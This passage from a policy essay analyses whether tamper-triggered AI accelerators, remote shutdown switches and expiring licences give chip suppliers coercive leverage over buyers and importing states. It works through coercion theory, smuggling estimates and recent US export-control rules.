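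Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to track chips and to stop them from starting if they were not properly licensed. The act covers only the tracking. Infobae reports that Foster will propose operating licences next year, which each advanced processor would check before connecting. If those licences expired or the government could revoke them, his bill would create the kind of outside control that Beijing fears.

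### Threats, offers and leverage

Two classic accounts of coercion help to separate the cases. In *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued roughly that one party coerces another by threatening a consequence that makes an action much less attractive, when the other party refrains from the action at least partly to avoid that consequence. A threat makes people worse off than they would be in the normal and expected course of events, while an offer makes them better off. In his example, an addict's regular dealer refuses to hand over the usual drugs unless the addict beats somebody up. This is a threat, but the same proposal from a stranger would be an offer.

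The strategist Thomas Schelling, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguished coercion from brute force. An army that seizes a bridge by force does not need anyone's agreement. Coercion requires the victim to choose to give in, so the victim must expect to be harmed if they refuse and to avoid that harm if they comply.

Schelling's condition can be written as a simple formula. The most that a buyer would pay to satisfy a demand is about

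leverage = (chance of loss after refusing − chance of loss after complying) × size of the loss

Suppose a country has 100,000 imported accelerators worth $30,000 each, or $3 billion in total. It believes there is a 20 percent chance that the supplier would shut them all down if the country refused a demand, and a 2 percent chance if the country complied. The supplier's leverage is then the difference, 18 percent, multiplied by $3 billion, or $540 million. If the country expected a shutdown whatever it did, the leverage would be zero, because complying would gain it nothing.

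### The case for a local trigger

The argument that a local trigger avoids coercion has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To coerce a buyer through its chips, a supplier must be able to choose after the sale whether to impose a loss.
2. A purely local trigger gives the supplier no such choice.
3. The conditions that set off the trigger are known to the owner and within the owner's control.
4. A purely local trigger therefore gives the supplier no leverage of this kind.

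Petrie and colleagues make a related claim about flexHEG devices that only verify how their owners use them. Applying it to a trigger that can destroy the chip goes beyond their claim, and each premise needs some qualification.

#### Penalties fixed in advance

The first premise is too strong. Schelling observed that giving up a choice can make a threat more effective, because the other side can no longer hope that whoever made the threat will change their mind. A tripwire works this way, and so does a tamper trigger, since the circuit disables the chip automatically and there is no one to persuade.

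Suppose a supplier sells accelerators with a fixed limit on the size of training runs and a trigger that destroys the processor if anyone tries to remove the limit. Three years later, the owner wants to train a larger model but is afraid to open the housing. The supplier has influenced that decision without doing anything since the sale. The two probabilities in the formula differ greatly for the act of opening the housing.

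But the supplier can't attach this penalty to a new demand. If it wants the owner's government to lower a tariff, it can't make the chips fail when the government refuses, or spare them when the government agrees. The premise should therefore refer to new demands, and the conclusion then covers only leverage for pressing them. That kind of leverage probably matters most to an importing state, because the state can't know when it buys the chips what the supplier will want in a later crisis.

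One reply to the objection about fixed penalties is that the buyer accepted them. In Nozick's terms, a supplier who says "you can have this chip, but it will destroy itself if you open it" is making an offer, because without the sale the buyer would have no chip. After the sale, the buyer normally expects the chip to keep working, so a new condition backed by a shutdown is a threat. The *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* proposes an offer in this sense, in which the US government would permit more exports of chips with a "High Security" certification for oversight and rule enforcement.

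A fixed penalty differs from a new threat, but its terms can still be unfair. A buyer with no comparable alternative may accept terms it would otherwise reject. The historian Chris Miller told Transformer that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were far better than anything China could make. People who rely on the data centre, or who later buy its used chips, never agreed to the terms. A buyer also can't agree to conditions that the supplier hasn't disclosed.

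The conditions also have to stay fixed. In December 2025, TRT World described Nvidia's location software as an optional update. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software reports on chips and does not disable them, but the change shows that an optional feature can soon become a requirement.

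#### Choices that remain with the supplier

The second premise is true of a purely local trigger by definition, but the accelerator a buyer purchases may also depend on outside signatures for updates and repairs.

European buyers of the American F-35 fighter have a similar worry. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, says that the aircraft has no kill switch. But he cites a Wired article in which a former US defence official describes a "kill chain" of maintenance, software updates and intelligence that the United States largely controls. An accelerator needs less support than a fighter and can keep computing without US intelligence, but a buyer should still ask which outside services the chip needs and how long it could run without them.

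Governments can also impose new conditions through law. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department released an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their data centre starts providing Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100s. The rule doesn't rely on a switch in the hardware, so a local trigger would not affect its force.

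Coercion also depends on what the buyer believes. A supplier without a shutdown command could pretend to have one, and the bluff might work on a buyer who could not inspect the chips. A supplier with a secret command can't threaten to use it without revealing that it exists, which would give foreign customers a strong reason to buy elsewhere. A secret switch therefore seems more useful for sabotage at the start of a war than for repeated bargaining. The H20 dispute suggests that suspicion can damage sales even when nobody has shown that a switch exists.

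#### What the owner can control

The third premise holds for deliberate tampering, because an owner can usually decide not to cut into a sealed housing. But no owner can rule out thieves, power surges or faulty sensors.

Accidental losses cost the owner money, but they don't by themselves give the supplier leverage. In the earlier example, 100 false alarms a year among 100,000 accelerators cost the owner about $3 million worth of chips, whether or not its government gives in to the supplier. The probability of loss is the same either way, so the difference in the formula is zero.

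Even without a remote off-switch, whoever decides whether to give a locked or repaired chip new keys has leverage over its owner. The table compares what a supplier could threaten over one year for the same fleet of $30,000 accelerators. It assumes that each enclosure holds eight accelerators, that each accelerator has a 5 percent annual chance of needing service, and that only the supplier controls re-enrolment.

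| What the supplier threatens | Accelerators out of service after a year | Their value |
|---|---|---|
| To send a stop command or refuse every licence renewal | 100,000 | $3 billion |
| To refuse re-enrolment after repairs, if one fault stops the whole enclosure | About 34,000 | $1 billion |
| To refuse re-enrolment after repairs, if the other accelerators keep running | 5,000 | $150 million |
| To refuse re-enrolment after false alarms only | 100 | $3 million |

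These are the values at stake, not adjusted for the chance that the supplier would carry out the threat. A badly designed device with a local trigger could therefore give the supplier a third as much leverage in a year as a remote switch, while a well-designed one would give it far less.

The owner also needs to know what sets off the trigger. Otherwise it can't avoid the temperatures that would disable the chip, and it would be harder to tell an accident from sabotage. Manufacturers may prefer to keep the sensor limits secret so that attackers can't work around them. But IBM already publishes the temperatures and voltages at which its 4770 encryption card pauses or erases its keys, so secrecy is not essential for a well-protected device.

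With these qualifications, the argument seems sound for the trigger itself, but it does not rule out such leverage through the rest of the accelerator.

### Four situations compared

The differences between the mechanisms are clearer in particular situations. The entries below are inferences from how each mechanism works, not results of tests.

| Situation | Remote shutdown | Expiring licence | Local trigger |
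|---|---|---|---|
| A host state seizes a foreign-owned data centre | The chips stop if the command arrives before the state cuts the connection | The chips stop when their licences lapse | The chips keep running until somebody tampers with them |
| A smuggled chip runs unopened | It stops if it is online and the sender knows about it | It stops if the issuer learns of the smuggling and refuses renewal | It keeps running |
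| A buyer opens a chip to look for a backdoor | Nothing happens automatically | The chip keeps running while licensed, unless the opening damages it | The chip erases its keys or destroys its processor |
| A supplier refuses re-enrolment in a crisis | The supplier can stop the whole fleet anyway | The supplier can stop the whole fleet anyway | Working chips continue, but locked or repaired ones stay out of service |

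#### A seized data centre

If a government takes over a foreign company's data centre, it may want the models stored there, the computing power, or both. A local trigger helps protect the models from anyone who opens the machines, but it does not stop the government from running the machines without opening them. The company could prepare for this by keeping the passwords abroad or holding its own command to lock the chips.

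If the owner holds the command that disables the chips, the chip supplier cannot use it to coerce the owner. But the owner or the owner's government could use it to put pressure on the host country if that country's hospitals or banks rely on the data centre.

The US government briefly had a rule on chip seizure. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS), set security conditions for "validated end users", companies that could receive controlled chips under a general authorisation. Supplement No. 10 required these companies to have procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips" (paragraph 14(c)) and software and hardware mechanisms "to detect and defeat tampering" (paragraph 14(d)).

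Both paragraphs applied to the data-centre operator, and neither required the chips to disable themselves. An operator might have satisfied the first with guards and emergency plans. In the second, "defeat" could include a tamper response that erases keys, but it could equally mean blocking unauthorised firmware. The rule is therefore evidence that the US government worried about seizure and tampering, but it is not a precedent for requiring chips to disable themselves.

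The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still formally in effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the interim rule on remote access rescinded the earlier rule and took effect on 19 November 2026.

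#### A buyer looking for a backdoor

A local trigger harms the importing state most when that state wants to inspect a chip. China's regulator asked Nvidia for evidence about the H20. If a future accelerator destroyed itself when opened, a Chinese laboratory that tried to gather its own evidence would lose the chip, even if it did not intend to break a rule.

The loss is smaller than it appears, because imaging a chip's layers destroys the chip anyway. Erasing the keys leaves the circuits in place, and setting antifuses changes only certain elements, so most of the layout should still be visible. A damaging voltage could obscure the evidence in the areas it burned, and physical destruction might remove all of the evidence.

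The trigger is a greater obstacle to probing a chip while it runs, which can reveal behaviour that photographs do not show. An importing state could ask for some chips without the destructive response, but it would then have to trust that they were otherwise identical to the rest. It would be better for inspectors to test a random sample and for the manufacturer to replace the chips they ruin. Replacing 300 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would cost 0.3 percent of the fleet's price. The supplier could put this in the contract, so that the buyer would not lose chips by inspecting them.

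#### A refusal during a crisis

A supplier that refuses to re-enrol chips uses much the same kind of pressure as Nozick's dealer. If it has routinely given repaired chips new keys for two years, the buyer reasonably expects it to continue, so refusing unless the buyer's government changes a policy is a threat. The refusal would be an unpleasant term of sale rather than a threat if the contract had said from the start that the supplier would never re-enrol a chip.

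The crisis can make such a refusal more likely. Governments often restrict exports to an opponent, so even a willing supplier might be unable to send new keys lawfully. The effect on the data centre is much the same whether or not the refusal was meant as coercion. Besides arranging for independent certifiers, the buyer can keep enough spare accelerators to last through a long dispute.

### The diverted chip that nobody opens

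A drawback of giving up the remote off-switch is that an accelerator smuggled intact into a forbidden country would still work when plugged in, because the local trigger would have no tampering to detect.

Many smugglers would have no reason to open the housing. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 that go straight into a data-centre rack. Kellerman cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, or about 10 percent of the country's AI training capacity. Higher estimates put the share at up to 40 percent.

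A rough calculation shows what an authority gives up. Suppose smugglers divert 10,000 new accelerators with a working life of three years, and five percent fail beyond repair each year. Licences last 90 days and their renewal dates are spread evenly, so when the authority decides to stop renewing them, the average chip has 45 days left on its licence.

| Mechanism | When the authority learns of the diversion | Computing the smugglers get, in accelerator-years |
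|---|---|---|
| Local trigger only | At any time | 27,800 |
| Expiring licence | Immediately | 1,200 |
| Expiring licence | After six months | 6,100 |
| Expiring licence | Never | 27,800 |
| Remote shutdown, chips online | After six months | 4,900 |
| Remote shutdown, chips offline | At any time | 27,800 |

With a licence and prompt detection, the smugglers would get only about 4 percent of the computing they would get from chips with a local trigger. That is a large difference for anyone who mainly wants to enforce export controls. But the licence doesn't help if the authority never learns that the chips were diverted, so location checks are valuable even with a shutdown mechanism.

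The trigger might also respond to the chip's location. Kellerman describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which a chip measures signal delays from several known points and deactivates itself or limits its functions in an unauthorised area. Nobody would have to send a stop command, but the chip would need messages from outside to work out where it was, because satellite positioning signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

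The designers would then have to decide what the chip does when no messages arrive. If it keeps running, a smuggler can unplug it from the network and avoid the check. If it stops, it again depends on whoever operates the servers. Because a chip can't reliably measure its location on its own, it can't both identify every diversion and be immune to outside pressure.

Authorities have other responses to diversion, such as prosecuting the smugglers and refusing further sales. These responses work badly against the shell companies Grunewald describes, which relabel the chips, ship them on and disappear, but better against a large cloud company that wants to keep buying chips.

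### What each side would want

Supporters of stronger enforcement disagree about how much control the chip should contain. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that location software is feasible because prototypes already work on H100s. It accuses trade associations of setting an impossible condition by demanding proof that the system works at global scale before anyone deploys it. Location checks could also be cheap. IAPS estimates that they would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total.

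For these campaigners, a local trigger would be useful for protecting the location check from tampering. Foster's plan for operating licences goes further. It would also cover chips that are diverted without being tampered with, but it would give the licensing authority leverage over every buyer. Someone who considers smuggling the greatest danger might accept that, though they should not call the licence a local safeguard.

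Manufacturers worry about feasibility and sales. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae. Yet Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Trade groups also say compulsory tracking would push foreign customers towards Chinese competitors, as Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports.

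The commercial objection deserves some weight, even though the industry has an obvious interest in making it. Transformer notes that location checks do not require a kill switch, but overseas customers may not trust the distinction. A manufacturer would have the same difficulty with a tamper trigger. It could truthfully advertise that nobody can shut the chip down remotely, but many customers might still notice only that it contains a self-destruct mechanism.

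Importing states can respond by buying elsewhere, but not all can do so quickly. Ten days before the H20 summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned of foreign chips with hidden backdoors and suggested domestic ones for sensitive work. The European Union has committed €43 billion to raising its share of world chip production from 10 to 20 percent by 2030, but Kellerman cites estimates that it will reach only 11.7 percent. An importer that can't switch quickly has good reason to prefer a local trigger to an expiring licence, and even better reason to prefer a chip with neither. Before accepting the trigger, it should insist on the right to take apart random samples of the chips and on a source of new keys that the supplier can't cut off.
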